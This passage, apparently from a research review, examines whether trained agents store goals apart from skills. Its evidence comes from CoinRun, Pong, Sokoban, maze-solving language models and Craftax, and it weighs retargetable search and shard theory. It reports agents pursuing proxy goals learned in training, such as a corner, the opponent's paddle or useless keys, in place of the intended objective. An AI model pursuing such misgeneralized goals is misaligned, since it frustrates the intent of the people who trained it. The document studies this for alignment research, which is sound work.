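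The harm could be explained by directions that respond to more than one kind of object. In a longer list of directions from the same layer, one is labeled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". If later layers use it both to avoid buzzsaws and to find places to land, projecting it out would hide more buzzsaws but also make the agent miss platforms. Hilton later pointed out that this direction often responds to platforms with no buzzsaw nearby, although every screen chosen to illustrate it contains a buzzsaw. Those screens show only the strongest responses, so an experimenter could easily mistake such a direction for a pure buzzsaw detector.

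The edit stopped the agent from perceiving buzzsaws, but it didn't remove a goal. Dodging buzzsaws is part of the agent's skill, and whatever makes the agent run to the right stayed in place. Still, the result shows that one part of a skill can be removed from a network while the rest keeps working.

However, buzzsaws may be an unusually easy case. Hilton and colleagues suggest that networks develop recognizable features for things that vary enough between training levels. Two of the researchers judged about 20% of features interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels, and about 84% in networks trained on 100,000. The team describes these ratings as subjective and the hypothesis as highly unproven. If it is right, training would have favored a separate signal for buzzsaws, which turn up in many places, but would have done little to separate the coin, the end wall and the direction "right",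 which always went together.

### When the coin moved

In ordinary CoinRun levels, seeing the coin contributed to a higher value estimate by Hilton and colleagues' agent, so the coin seemed to matter to it. Langosco and colleagues ran the same network in levels where the coin was somewhere else. The agent ignored the coin, as their own agents did, and the coin generally no longer raised its value estimate.

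As with the cheese and the corner, training could not have determined how much the coin should raise the value estimate. Hilton and colleagues give the example of an estimate that should rise by two percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could produce that rise by adding one point for the coin and one for the long wall beside it, or by adding three for the coin and subtracting one for the wall.

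Langosco and colleagues then repeated the search for features on screens from levels with moved coins. In ordinary levels, one direction had clearly responded to coins. In the altered levels, coins appeared among the examples for several directions, sometimes with buzzsaws and sometimes with colored ground, and no direction seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. The team found this hard to interpret. They got a clearer result from a plot of a single run, in which the value estimate peaked just before the far wall.

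If one direction does represent both coins and buzzsaws, removing the agent's response to coins would also make it worse at avoiding hazards. Hilton agreed that the agent was trying to reach the end of the level, but gave several reasons to doubt the feature analysis. The network learned on the original CoinRun, but the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks two gray squares that show the agent's speed, so the screens differed from the training screens in more than the coin's position. The team also used the altered levels both to select the directions and to measure their contributions, so it could have missed a coin direction whose contribution had only weakened. Finally, a direction that gives coins only a small weight may still have coins in most of its strongest examples.

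Hilton also noted that the coin's contribution could have fallen for two reasons, and expected a mixture of both. The early layers may respond less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, which would be a failure to detect it. Or the later layers may give the same response less weight, which would be closer to not valuing it. Neither would directly show why the agent acts as it does, because the critic does not choose actions.

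In the original network, a direction that responds strongly to coins also responds to one of the speed squares when the agent is moving right at full speed. The two responses occur in different parts of the screen, but the kind of edit used for buzzsaws affects the whole screen. Using it to blind the agent to coins would also hide some information about the agent's speed, which it probably needs to time its jumps. If the agent then fell into more pits, the cause could be the missing speed signal rather than the blindness to coins. Limiting the edit to the area outside the speed squares would avoid this problem.

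### Why "move right" is hard to remove

An experimenter can make a buzzsaw invisible or compare screens with and without one. They can't do either with the right-hand side of the screen, because every CoinRun screen has one, just as every maze has a top-right corner. A constant push to the right may not even be an activation, since adding a fixed number to the score for "right" in the last layer would have the same effect.

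The game's physics also makes the skill depend on the push. The left and right controls have less effect in midair, so an agent has to build up speed before it jumps over a wide pit. With a weaker push, it could detect the pit, jump at the right moment and still fall in. Even an agent that could still jump perfectly would earn nothing if it no longer headed for the end of the level with the coin.

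Mirrored levels, with the coin at the left end, would not be a good test. The agent has never practiced long runs to the left, and coins never appeared in the left half of the screen while Hilton's agent was training. Even an unedited agent would probably fail, so there would be no baseline to compare the edited agent with.

A more informative test would remove the network's own signal for "right" and then add a constant bonus to the score for moving right. If the agent cleared pits again, its skill would need only a constant push to the right. If it still fell, the signal had probably also carried information about obstacles or timing.

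Nobody seems to have published an ablation of the push to the right. An online commenter proposed training such an agent again, tracing the circuit behind "run toward the right" and following its development through copies of the network saved during training. The commenter also suggested tracing the circuits for avoiding pits and jumping over ledges, to see how much of the network they share with the first circuit. The commenter thought this should be possible because researchers had already traced circuits in much larger language models.

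In the closest experiment, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, removed movement along one axis from much smaller networks. They trained agents on tiny grids while penalizing long connections between units, and the networks split into modules that each handled movement along one axis. Disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 95%. In the tasks with moving obstacles, disabling a module lowered the success rate but did not increase the share of moves that ended in failure, so the remaining modules still worked.

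Each module, however, combined the target's position along its axis with the actions for getting there. Disabling a module removed both the agent's pursuit of a target in that direction and its ability to move that way. Removing "right" from a CoinRun agent could have the same effect, and CoinRun agents aren't trained in a way that encourages separate modules.

### Pong players that relied on the wrong paddle

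In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and the first to 21 points wins. The scores below are the agent's points minus its opponent's, so they range from −21 to 21. The built-in opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reports a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. The paddle may even be the more reliable guide, because the ball flickers on the screen.

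They discovered this with agents designed to be readable. A concept bottleneck makes a network base its decisions on quantities that people understand. These agents first list the objects on the screen and their positions, then calculate relations between them, such as vertical distances. A small network learns to choose actions from these numbers, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no conditions. In the Pong example they show, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Maps of the important parts of the screen had not revealed this problem in ordinary convolutional agents, since they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

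The researchers checked the finding by making the opponent's paddle invisible while it went on playing. Both the readable and the convolutional agents dropped to the level of random play. But hiding the paddle also produces screens unlike any in training, which could disturb an agent for other reasons. A second version keeps the paddle visible but freezes it while the ball travels toward the agent, so its position is misleading when the agent has to position its own paddle.

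In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) tested PPO agents on this second version. Their average score fell from 16.0 to −12.6, compared with −20.1 for random play. Agents trained on the altered game scored 18.1, so the change had not made it too hard. A larger study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025), compared agents trained in different ways, all on ordinary Pong.

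| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent freezes |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning, four versions | 5 to 20 | −18 to −13 |
| PPO, ordinary images | 18 | −15 |
| PPO, list of objects and positions | 19 | −20 |
| PPO, four kinds of simplified images showing objects | 18 to 19 | 3 to 17 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| Concept-bottleneck agent | 16 | 17 |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

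In the altered game, the PPO agent with ordinary images kept only about 15% of its lead over random play. IMPALA, another algorithm that trains an actor and a critic, kept about 90%, so an agent can learn Pong without depending on the opponent's paddle. Human players did slightly better in the altered game than in the original, but they always played it second, when they had more practice.

An agent that receives a list of objects can depend on the opponent's paddle even more than one that receives images. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) explains that naming the objects does not break the correlation between them. The ball's path determines where the agent has to be, while the opponent's paddle is only correlated with it. The agents with simplified images did much better, but they had trained for 40 million frames instead of 200 million, which may have affected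 how much they relied on the paddle. The concept-bottleneck agent that kept its score had presumably trained without access to the opponent's position.

### A proxy goal or a cue?

*HackAtari* treats the Pong result as goal misgeneralization and describes agents that learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. On that account, the agent's proxy goal is to stay level with that paddle. The 2025 study describes an agent that uses the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height, which would mean it is still trying to return the ball but relies on a cue that has become misleading.

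Behavior in the altered game does not distinguish between the two descriptions. If the opponent's paddle freezes near the top while the ball heads for the bottom, the agent will go to the top and miss under either description.

In the altered game, the agent lost most of its skill at returning the ball, but it may have kept all of its skill at moving the paddle to a chosen height. *JAXtari* (2026), a newer set of Atari games, includes a version of Pong with a randomly moving opponent that could help measure the second skill. Closely matching the opponent's movements would show that an agent could still pursue a target competently, though a useless one, whereas erratic movement would show that it had lost this skill too.

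If the agent receives a list of positions, the experimenter could go further and replace the height of the opponent's paddle with the height of the ball in that list. The two are almost equal in ordinary play, so the network would receive nearly normal inputs, and it should return the ball even when the real opponent freezes. If it did, that would show that the agent could still position its paddle and had only been taking its target from the wrong input.

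For a study of entanglement, it is safer to treat the paddle as a cue than as a proxy goal. Hiding it removes information the agent needs to know where to go, which would lower the score even if the network stored its goals and skills separately. The definition of entanglement works only if the experimenter first specifies a skill the agent could still use without the proxy. Otherwise, any information that helps an agent win could count as a proxy goal entangled with winning.

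Results from other games in the 2025 study also need careful interpretation. In Kangaroo, the player earns points for punching monkeys as well as for climbing to a captive baby kangaroo. When the researchers removed the monkeys and falling coconuts, the PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0. The agent may have lost its ability to climb, or it may have had little reason to climb with nothing to punch. Freeway is easier to interpret because the goal of reaching the far side of a road stays the same. When the researchers stopped all the cars, people's average score doubled from 18 to 36, but the PPO agent's fell from 31 to about 8. The agent's way of crossing evidently depended on moving cars, even though the cars are not a plausible goal.

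Agents can also learn Pong without seeing the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues trained concept-bottleneck agents without access to the opponent's paddle. These agents scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for agents that had access, and they could also play when the paddle was invisible. Soligo and colleagues found something similar with small networks that received only positions and speeds. Their original networks kept strong connections to the opponent's position, but new networks trained without that input could still win every game.

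These successes came from newly trained agents, so they don't show how much skill an existing agent would keep after an edit. Soligo and colleagues found that a Pong network with 37 parameters could win every game. In a network that small, an experimenter could cut the connections from the opponent's position, leave everything else unchanged and count how many balls the agent still returns.

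## Would an agent that searches keep its goal in a separate place?

Researchers who edit a maze-solving or CoinRun agent have to guess which part of the network holds its goal, because training never required the network to store a goal in any one place. An agent that works by search might be easier to edit. It considers possible plans and picks one that leads to its goal, so some part of it has to specify the goal. If that part is separate from the machinery that finds plans, researchers could remove a proxy goal without damaging the agent's skill.

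### The case for a replaceable goal

John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes using this separation to correct agents that have learned the wrong goal. The argument has three steps:

- Capable systems will come to contain general-purpose search, an internal procedure that can find plans for a wide range of problems.
- A procedure that serves many goals can't have one of them built in, so it has to take its goal as an input, much as a navigation app takes an address.
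- Researchers who understand the network well enough can therefore find that input and replace it.

Wentworth calls such a search retargetable. In the simulated mouse, researchers would look for the input that holds the corner and replace the corner with the network's representation of cheese. The mouse would then use its existing route-finding to reach the cheese. This assumes that the network represents the new goal in a usable form. Wentworth grants that both this assumption and the one about search could fail, and doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

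The second step is close to true by definition, but the first is a prediction about what training produces. A follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022), defends that prediction. Training on varied problems favors methods that help with many of them, and search helps with nearly all. General methods can also be simple, and training tends to find simple solutions because they leave many parameters free to vary, so more parameter settings produce them. Wentworth thinks the search would probably outline a solution and treat each gap as a smaller problem, because trying one complete plan after another would take far too much computation.

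Searching in this way gives a direct reason to expect a goal input. If an agent has to fetch a key before it can open a door, it must run the same search once for the key and once for the door, so its goal must change while it works. Wentworth also points out that people can take on very different goals. One person's job over a couple of years included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and moderating online debates. Wentworth concedes that most people rarely use this ability and mostly repeat solutions they already know.

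The mouse's training lacked this variety because the cheese was always near the same corner. Wentworth's argument therefore gives little reason to expect general-purpose search in its network, even though changing a single activation often redirected the mouse.

### Heuristics that serve only one goal

The main objection came from Rohin Shah, first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, in the comments on Wentworth's post. Shah doubts that the systems people care about will contain retargetable search, because this is a very specific claim about how intelligence works and the arguments for it seem weak. A second point matters more here because it applies even to agents that do search. An agent that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, so most of its skill lies in which plans it comes up with. If a mouse thinks of ten routes and they all lead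 to the corner, retargeting its search to pick the route that ends nearest the cheese won't get it to the cheese.

Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program. Stockfish looks ahead through possible moves and decides which lines to follow using specialized heuristics that estimate whether a move is likely to win. If someone changed its goal to collecting as many pawns as possible, it could still look ahead, but its heuristics would no longer pick out the right lines. Its endgame table, which lists the result of best play for positions with few pieces, would be useless until someone recomputed it for the new goal. The commenter expects good heuristics to multiply the speed of a search, so an agent that lost them would be far behind other agents.

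The standard route-finding algorithm A* shows how this can happen. Suppose it searches an open grid of five by five cells, starting at the center, (3, 3), and moving one cell up, down, left or right at a time. It keeps a list of candidate cells and repeatedly expands one of them, which means adding that cell's neighbors to the list. It always expands the candidate with the lowest value of

f = g + h,

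where g is the number of steps from the start to the cell and h is an estimate of the steps still to go. If the goal is the corner (5, 5), a good estimate for the cell (x, y) is

h = (5 − x) + (5 − y).

The search ends when A* expands a cell that passes the goal test, which checks whether the cell is (5, 5).

Suppose an experimenter changes the goal test to (1, 1) but leaves the estimate unchanged. A* first expands the nine cells with an f of 4, which form the block between the center and (5, 5). Every step away from the old corner adds 1 to g and 1 to h, so f rises by 2. The new goal has a g of 4 and an h of 8, which gives it an f of 12, the highest on the grid, so A* expands every other cell before reaching it.

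| Goal test | Distance estimate | Cells expanded |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | To (5, 5) | 5 to 9 |
| (1, 1) | To (5, 5) | 25 |
| (1, 1) | None (h = 0 everywhere) | 22 to 25 |
| (1, 1) | To (1, 1) | 5 to 9 |

The ranges depend on how A* breaks ties between cells with equal f. A* finds a shortest route of four steps in every row, so the goal could be replaced. But the search was fast only because of the estimate, and the estimate worked only for the old goal. For the new goal, it was no better than having no estimate. The difference between the old estimate and the right one grows with the size of the grid. On a 101 by 101 grid, A* expands all 10,201 cells with the old estimate but can expand as few as 101 with the right one.

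An agent with limited search time could still go to the old goal after its goal test is changed. Suppose it can expand only nine cells before each move and then heads for the expanded cell with the lowest estimate h. It would still search only the block leading to (5, 5), and it would walk to (5, 5). An experimenter who had correctly found and replaced the goal test would think the edit had failed. The estimate is the entangled part of this agent because it both draws the agent to the old corner and makes it quick.

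### Can a search make its own heuristics?

Wentworth replied that a general search can generate its heuristics as it goes. One way is relaxation, which means dropping some of the rules and solving the easier problem that remains. If the walls of a maze didn't exist, the distance to any destination would be easy to calculate, and that distance is a useful estimate for the real maze. On the five-by-five grid, the estimate for a goal at (a, b) is

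h = |x − a| + |y − b|.

Changing a and b now changes both the goal test and the estimate, and A* needs only five to nine expansions to find a corner it has never searched for. Wentworth expects trained systems to combine methods like this with heuristics that are specific to an environment but not to any particular goal in it.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a network's heuristics work like this formula or like a table of distances to one place. On the small grid, a table for one goal has 25 entries and tables for all 25 possible goals have 625, so an agent with many goals would benefit from learning the formula. If the goal is always (5, 5), the table and the formula give the same numbers, so reward can't favor either. Shah made a similar point about an agent that consists of a single search with a single goal. Since the search only ever serves that goal, training could well fill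 it with heuristics that work for no other goal.

Wentworth had a different design in mind, in which the agent uses search as a subroutine for one subproblem after another. Researchers would replace only the goal of the outermost search, so the agent could still look for keys and doors along the way. Shah asked why training wouldn't already have fixed that outermost goal, if fixing it did the agent no harm, but came to find the design plausible and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail in it. Shah still expected real systems to be closely fitted to their training tasks, with search playing a minor part. The two also disagreed about whether an adult human would be easy to retarget for someone who fully understood the person's brain and could edit it. Wentworth thought so, though the result would be quite unlike a normal person.

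Other commenters argued about how much skill an agent must keep when it is retargeted. People can pursue almost any goal, but they are much better at some than at others, and the same might be true of a retargeted agent. One commenter thought such an agent would lose out to agents that still had heuristics fitted to their goals. Another thought it could pursue its new goal inefficiently but well enough. In the A* example, 25 expansions may be acceptable if speed doesn't matter.

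### Plans in a Sokoban network

These arguments are about systems that search, and the mouse may not be one. There is better evidence of planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Three studies examined networks of a design called DRC, which are model-free like the maze agents but have a memory. These networks have three layers with 32 channels each. They run through the layers three times before every move and carry their activations over to the next move. Each position in a channel corresponds to a square of the puzzle.

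Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*) trained linear classifiers, known as probes, on the activations at each square. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square. Across the whole board, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Sometimes the network replaced a blocked route with a longer one, or assigned a box to a different target. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, its plans became more accurate.

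Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that individual channels hold the plan, so probes are not needed to read it. A high activation at a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means that the agent will push a box right from that square. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of the plan in this way.

To build a route, the network first uses weights that respond to the image to activate path channels next to the boxes and targets. Other weights then extend each piece of route one square at a time, straight ahead if possible and otherwise around a corner. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. When two routes for the same box compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Four networks trained from different random seeds had the same kinds of channels and weights.

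Researchers do not fully agree on whether to call this search. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) concluded with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value, because they found no representation of a plan's value. The 2025 study treats the path activations themselves as rough values and describes the network as pursuing a goal through internal planning.

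### Changing the route and changing the goal

To test whether the plans control behavior, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. They added a probe's "never" direction to the activations along the short route and a movement direction at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90.1 to 98.8% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 27.8 to 33.7% for random edits of similar size. Making the agent push a box the long way to a target succeeded less often, in 56.2 to 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1 to 31.5% for random edits.

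In the two studies led by Taufeeque, the researchers made similar edits while the agent played standard levels. The table shows how often the agent's behavior changed as intended. An edit counts as successful if any of the alternatives the researchers tried worked.

| What the edit tried to change | Editing along a probe's direction (2024) | Editing the channels themselves (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box moves | 82.5% | 86.3% |
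| Direction in which the agent moves | 20.7% | 53.2% |
| Which box the agent moves next | 15.1% | not reported |
| Which target gets a box next | 13.2% | not reported |

Edits to the few channels that hold only the agent's next move worked in about 99% of cases. Edits to the agent-direction channels partly failed because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

Nearly all these edits change the route without changing the goal. Only the last one concerns a destination, and it rarely worked. That is weak evidence that the destination is hard to separate from the rest, because the probe for the next target was the least accurate of the four and may have found the wrong direction in the activations. The network also may not store the next target separately, since the routes already determine it. And an agent that fills its targets in a different order still has the goal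 of getting boxes onto targets.

In one sense, the goal is easy to replace. Targets are in different places in every level, and the agent pushes boxes to wherever the image shows them, much as a navigation app follows whatever address it is given. Changing the kind of goal, for example so that the agent pushes boxes onto ordinary floor squares and ignores the targets, would mean removing the target signal from the real targets and adding it at the chosen squares. This would have to be done both in the eight channels that mainly mark targets and in the weights that start routes directly from the image. Nobody seems to have published such a swap.

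Existing findings about the network suggest that a false target could partly work. The weights that extend a route don't depend on how the route began. When Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes directly into the starting activations, the network extended both. But the target signal starts routes that grow backward from the target, and it also keeps routes that grow forward from a box from running past the target. A false target that only started routes might produce routes that overshoot.

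An ablation in the same study does not test this, because it never removed the target signal. At each step, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier moves, but the current image still showed the targets. The share of levels solved dropped by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 path channels, and by only 10.5% for the 37 others, which include the target channels.

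Some of the network's heuristics also seem to fit only the goal it trained on. In the 2024 study, edits often failed to make the agent push a box against a wall if the box would later have to leave that wall to reach a target. Avoiding such pushes helps the agent when boxes have to reach targets, but would hinder it if the new goal were to push boxes into corners, much as Stockfish's judgment of positions would hinder it in a game about collecting pawns.

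The network's preference for short routes is an even clearer case of a goal mixed with a skill. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, so short routes brought more reward. But the path channels don't record a route's length. Routes grow at a limited speed, so a short route usually connects a box to a target first and then suppresses competing routes. Taufeeque and colleagues separated route length from time to completion by starting the network with a 7-step route and a 13-step route, each drawn except for two squares. The network chose the 13-step route. When the 13-step route was missing three squares instead, the network chose the 7-step route.

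"The route that connects first" therefore resembles a proxy goal for "the shortest route". This proxy results from the way the network builds every route, so an experimenter couldn't look up a single value and replace it, and removing the proxy would mean changing how the network plans. However, this evidence comes from one level with artificial starting activations, and the researchers didn't try to remove the preference and measure how well the network then played.

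So we can't tell whether an agent's goal is separable just from the fact that it plans. Suppose the simulated mouse planned its routes backward from the top-right corner, using path channels like these. An experimenter could rewrite its route, but the weights that start every route at the corner would remain. When the edits to the Sokoban network stopped, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it, because the edits had changed its plan but not whatever produces its plans. The mouse would probably return to its corner goal in the same way.

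Researchers have had more success with the reverse, improving the network's skill without changing its goal. The network can't solve zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares, because its plans fade as they get longer. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve levels up to 25 by 25. None of the three studies gave the agent a proxy goal to remove, for example by always putting the target in the same corner during training.

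### A language model that gets its goal from a prompt

Language models receive much of their goal as text, so it is easy to replace from outside. Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B mazes to solve, and moving the goal symbol was enough to change where the model went. It is harder to establish whether the model keeps the goal separate after reading it.

The researchers first tried to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. Before the model reasoned about its move, a small neural network identified up to 75.7% of squares correctly, while a linear classifier identified only 39.1% on mazes of the same size. The goal's decoded position was somewhat imprecise, but the best guess was less than two steps off on average, even in 15 by 15 mazes. After the model had reasoned, overall accuracy dropped from about 75% to 60% and the goal became harder to locate, but the accuracy of predicting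 the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. An edit to the goal would therefore probably have to come early, before the model has turned the goal into a move.

The model's behavior fits these blurred maps fairly well. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal in the reconstructed maze. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% would have been right in the reconstructed one. Many of its mistakes may therefore come from misrepresenting where things are, though this agreement doesn't establish that the maps cause the moves.

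To test what caused the model's moves, the researchers swapped activations between paired mazes. This is the experiment described earlier, in which only edits to all layers changed the move. The mazes were seven by seven squares, each pair shared no optimal first move, and the model had chosen correctly in both. The researchers tried single-layer edits at the text of the whole maze, at only the squares that differed, and at the points before and after the model's reasoning. Even replacing the activations at the goal's own squares did not change the move.

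The edits to all layers don't reveal a separate goal either. They worked only at the text of the maze and immediately before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations at the maze text is much like showing the model the other maze. Replacing every layer immediately before the answer includes the last layer, which by then contains the other maze's move. The single-layer edits may have failed because other parts of the text had already picked up the goal's position in earlier layers. The researchers tested only three layers individually, so an edit to a few neighboring layers might still work. They also recorded only the next move, so it is unknown whether the model would have gone on to navigate competently to the new goal.

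Another result suggests that an agent with a replaceable goal may also pursue other things. Arghal and colleagues put a key in some mazes that had no door, so the key was useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. The researchers suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the attraction comes from training, not the prompt, and would remain if the prompt gave the model a new goal.

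## What do heuristic and shard accounts predict, and what supports them?

Some researchers think that most trained agents pursue several things, as the language model that fetched useless keys did. They expect agents to contain a collection of learned responses, or heuristics, that different situations trigger, rather than a general search with one goal. Such an agent could mix its goals with its skill, but it could also keep them separate.

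### How reward could build many goals

The best-known account of this kind is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a researcher, summarized it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), which describes human values as "shards" that past rewards have formed and that influence decisions depending on the context. When a friend smiles, for instance, a person's brain registers a reward and strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke.

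Pope and Turner also tell a longer story about a baby and a pouch of apple juice. At first, the reward of tasting sugar strengthens a reflex to reach for a pouch in the middle of her view. Once she can keep track of things she doesn't see, reward also strengthens turning around when the juice is behind her. Later she learns to plan, and the influences that formed around juice make her more likely to choose plans she expects to end in juice. Pope and Turner expect something similar in agents trained by reinforcement learning.

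The learning rule gives a reason to expect such dependence on context. Suppose a network gives each action a score, which is a weighted sum of some internal signals, and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e raised to their scores. If an action with probability p turns out better than expected by an amount A, a basic update changes the weight from a signal of strength x to that action in proportion to

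A(1 − p)x.

With A = 1 and p = 0.5, the change is 0.5 for a signal of strength 1, 0.05 for a signal of strength 0.1, and zero for an absent signal. Reward therefore strengthens only the influences that were active at the time. The simulated mouse found cheese only near the top-right corner during training, and cheese near that corner still attracts it most.

In machine-learning terms, a shard would be a fairly independent part of the network that raises the scores of certain actions in certain situations. Suppose that, at a junction, the cheese is up and the corner is to the right. The corner shard adds 1 to the score for "right". The cheese shard adds 2 to the score for "up" if the cheese is near the corner, but only 0.5 if it is far away. If we ignore other moves, the mouse goes up with a probability of 73% when the cheese is near the corner and 38% when it is far away. The network learned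 these responses during training, and the situation determines how strong each one is, without any part of the network comparing plans.

Real networks may not divide so neatly into separate circuits. In image classifiers, curve detectors feed into fur detectors, which feed into dog detectors, and the features in one layer typically depend on many features in the layer below. That looks more like one big circuit than a set of independent ones. Language models offer better examples of separate circuits for particular tasks. If a game-playing agent is more like the image classifiers, removing any one influence could disturb the others. An agent might also first identify what kind of situation it is in and then compute a single response, in which case there would be no competing influences on its actions.

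### One goal or many, apart or mixed

An agent can have one goal or many, and in either case it may or may not store them separately from its skill. People often conflate the number of goals with how the agent stores them, because the usual example of a single goal is Wentworth's retargetable search and the usual example of many goals is a bundle of reflexes.

| | Goals stored apart from skill | Goals mixed with skill |
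|---|---|---|
| One goal | A search with a replaceable goal (Wentworth) | A search whose heuristics work only for its usual goal (Shah's objection) |
| Many goals | Shards that share one planner or route-finder | Reflexes that each combine an aim with a way of achieving it |

An agent can have two shards with different goals, neither of which is entangled with its skill. In the junction example, suppose both shards rely on one route-finder, which gives the first step toward any square. The corner shard then only sets how strongly the mouse favors the step toward the corner. If an experimenter reduces that strength from 1 to 0, the probability that the mouse goes up to the distant cheese rises from 38% to 62%, and the route-finder works as before.

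If each shard instead has its own way of finding routes, the cheese shard may have learned only how to cover the last few squares, because the corner shard had always brought the mouse across the maze. Without the corner shard, the mouse could still reach nearby cheese but not cheese farther away. An experimenter could recognize this kind of entanglement because the loss of skill would grow with the distance to the cheese.

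A single goal can also be inseparable from skill. A robot that works in one building might navigate using only a table that lists, for every room, the door that leads toward its charging station. Its behavior perfectly fits the single goal of reaching the charging station, but no entry in the table stands for the station. Erasing the table to remove the goal would leave the robot unable to find its way to any room.

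An agent like this robot often takes fewer resources to build. *orthogonality is expensive*, a short post on general-purpose systems, points out that an agent with a fixed reward needn't learn about anything irrelevant to it and can store answers to recurring patterns. An agent that could pursue any goal equally well would have to give up these efficiencies. The post treats this as a trade-off, with different designs at different points between full specialization and full generality.

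Shard theory fits more than one cell of the table. The baby's first reflex combines a target with a movement, so removing one removes the other. By the time she plans, her shards influence a shared planner and world model, and one could in principle delete the juice shard without harming either. Mini and colleagues treated the mouse's goals as separable when they described a "motivational API" in its network, a set of controls that let them change its goals while the rest kept running. The number of goals can also change over time. Turner has speculated that the shards of an agent able to reflect on itself might settle into a compromise and from then on act like one goal.

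Pope's description of human values makes it look harder to separate values cleanly from competence. In an interview on AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety, Pope said that values consist partly of preferences among plans and partly of a tendency to think of some plans and not others. People who want to get their mother out of a burning building think of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion throwing her body clear, though that would also get her out. It might be possible to remove a preference without affecting the planner, but the tendency to think of sensible plans is a large part of being good at planning. Shah made much the same point about retargeting a search.

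The host, Daniel Filan, asked whether the value-laden part of coming up with ideas differs structurally from the part that reflects only habit or convenience. Pope answered "sort of," but distinguished tendencies only by whether other people approve of them and whether the person endorses them on reflection. For example, people want to stay good, but would happily take a pill that made them better at programming in JavaScript than in Python. Neither difference would help an experimenter find a boundary between values and habits inside a network.

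### Searching a Craftax agent for goals

The Craftax agent in *Searching for Goals* had many more things to pursue than the mouse. Bush, who also led one of the Sokoban studies, wanted to know whether the agent's goals could be found and changed. Craftax is a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which the player gathers resources, crafts tools, fights monsters and tries to stay alive, and earns reward for increasingly complex achievements. The agent was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about 5 million parameters. It received a symbolic description of the game instead of an image, along with its recent observations. Bush trained it for 1 billion steps with PPO, hoping that the game's many subgoals would encourage long-range planning that could be redirected.

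Bush first looked for goals in the activations by training linear probes to predict which of several subgoals the agent was likely to be pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the raw observation, since a player's surroundings and inventory often make the next step obvious. Using the probes' directions as steering vectors didn't make the agent pursue other goals. Bush concluded that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals.

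The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. If the observation already reveals the likely goal, a probe can succeed by decoding the observation from the activations, whether or not they also contain a goal signal. The probe might learn a direction that means "hungry, with a cow nearby", and adding that direction wouldn't necessarily make the agent hunt. The steering may therefore have failed because the directions were wrong. A more informative test would compare moments when the agent sees the same thing but then acts differently, which is possible because it remembers earlier observations.

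Bush then turned to the weights. Researchers had found that much of what a language model gains from additional training, or fine-tuning, depends on a small share of its weights. To see whether the same was true of goals, Bush went through three steps:

1. Fine-tune copies of the agent for 50 million steps, each with a different reward. One copy earned reward only for killing cows, for example, and others for crafting torches, gathering coal or building bridges across water. A penalty on the absolute size of the changes kept the weights close to their original values.
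2. Rank the weights by how much they changed, and graft only the most-changed ones onto the original agent.
3. Let the grafted agent play 1,000 episodes and measure how much of the new reward it earns.

Grafting 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the network, was enough for the original agent to do as well as the fine-tuned copy. The grafted agent could still find cows and survive long enough to hunt them, so a large change in what it pursued didn't require rebuilding its skill.

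A penalty of this kind favors changing a few weights a lot over changing many weights slightly, so the small number of changed weights is weaker evidence than it seems. A small change can also redirect a network even if it is made somewhere other than where the goal is stored.

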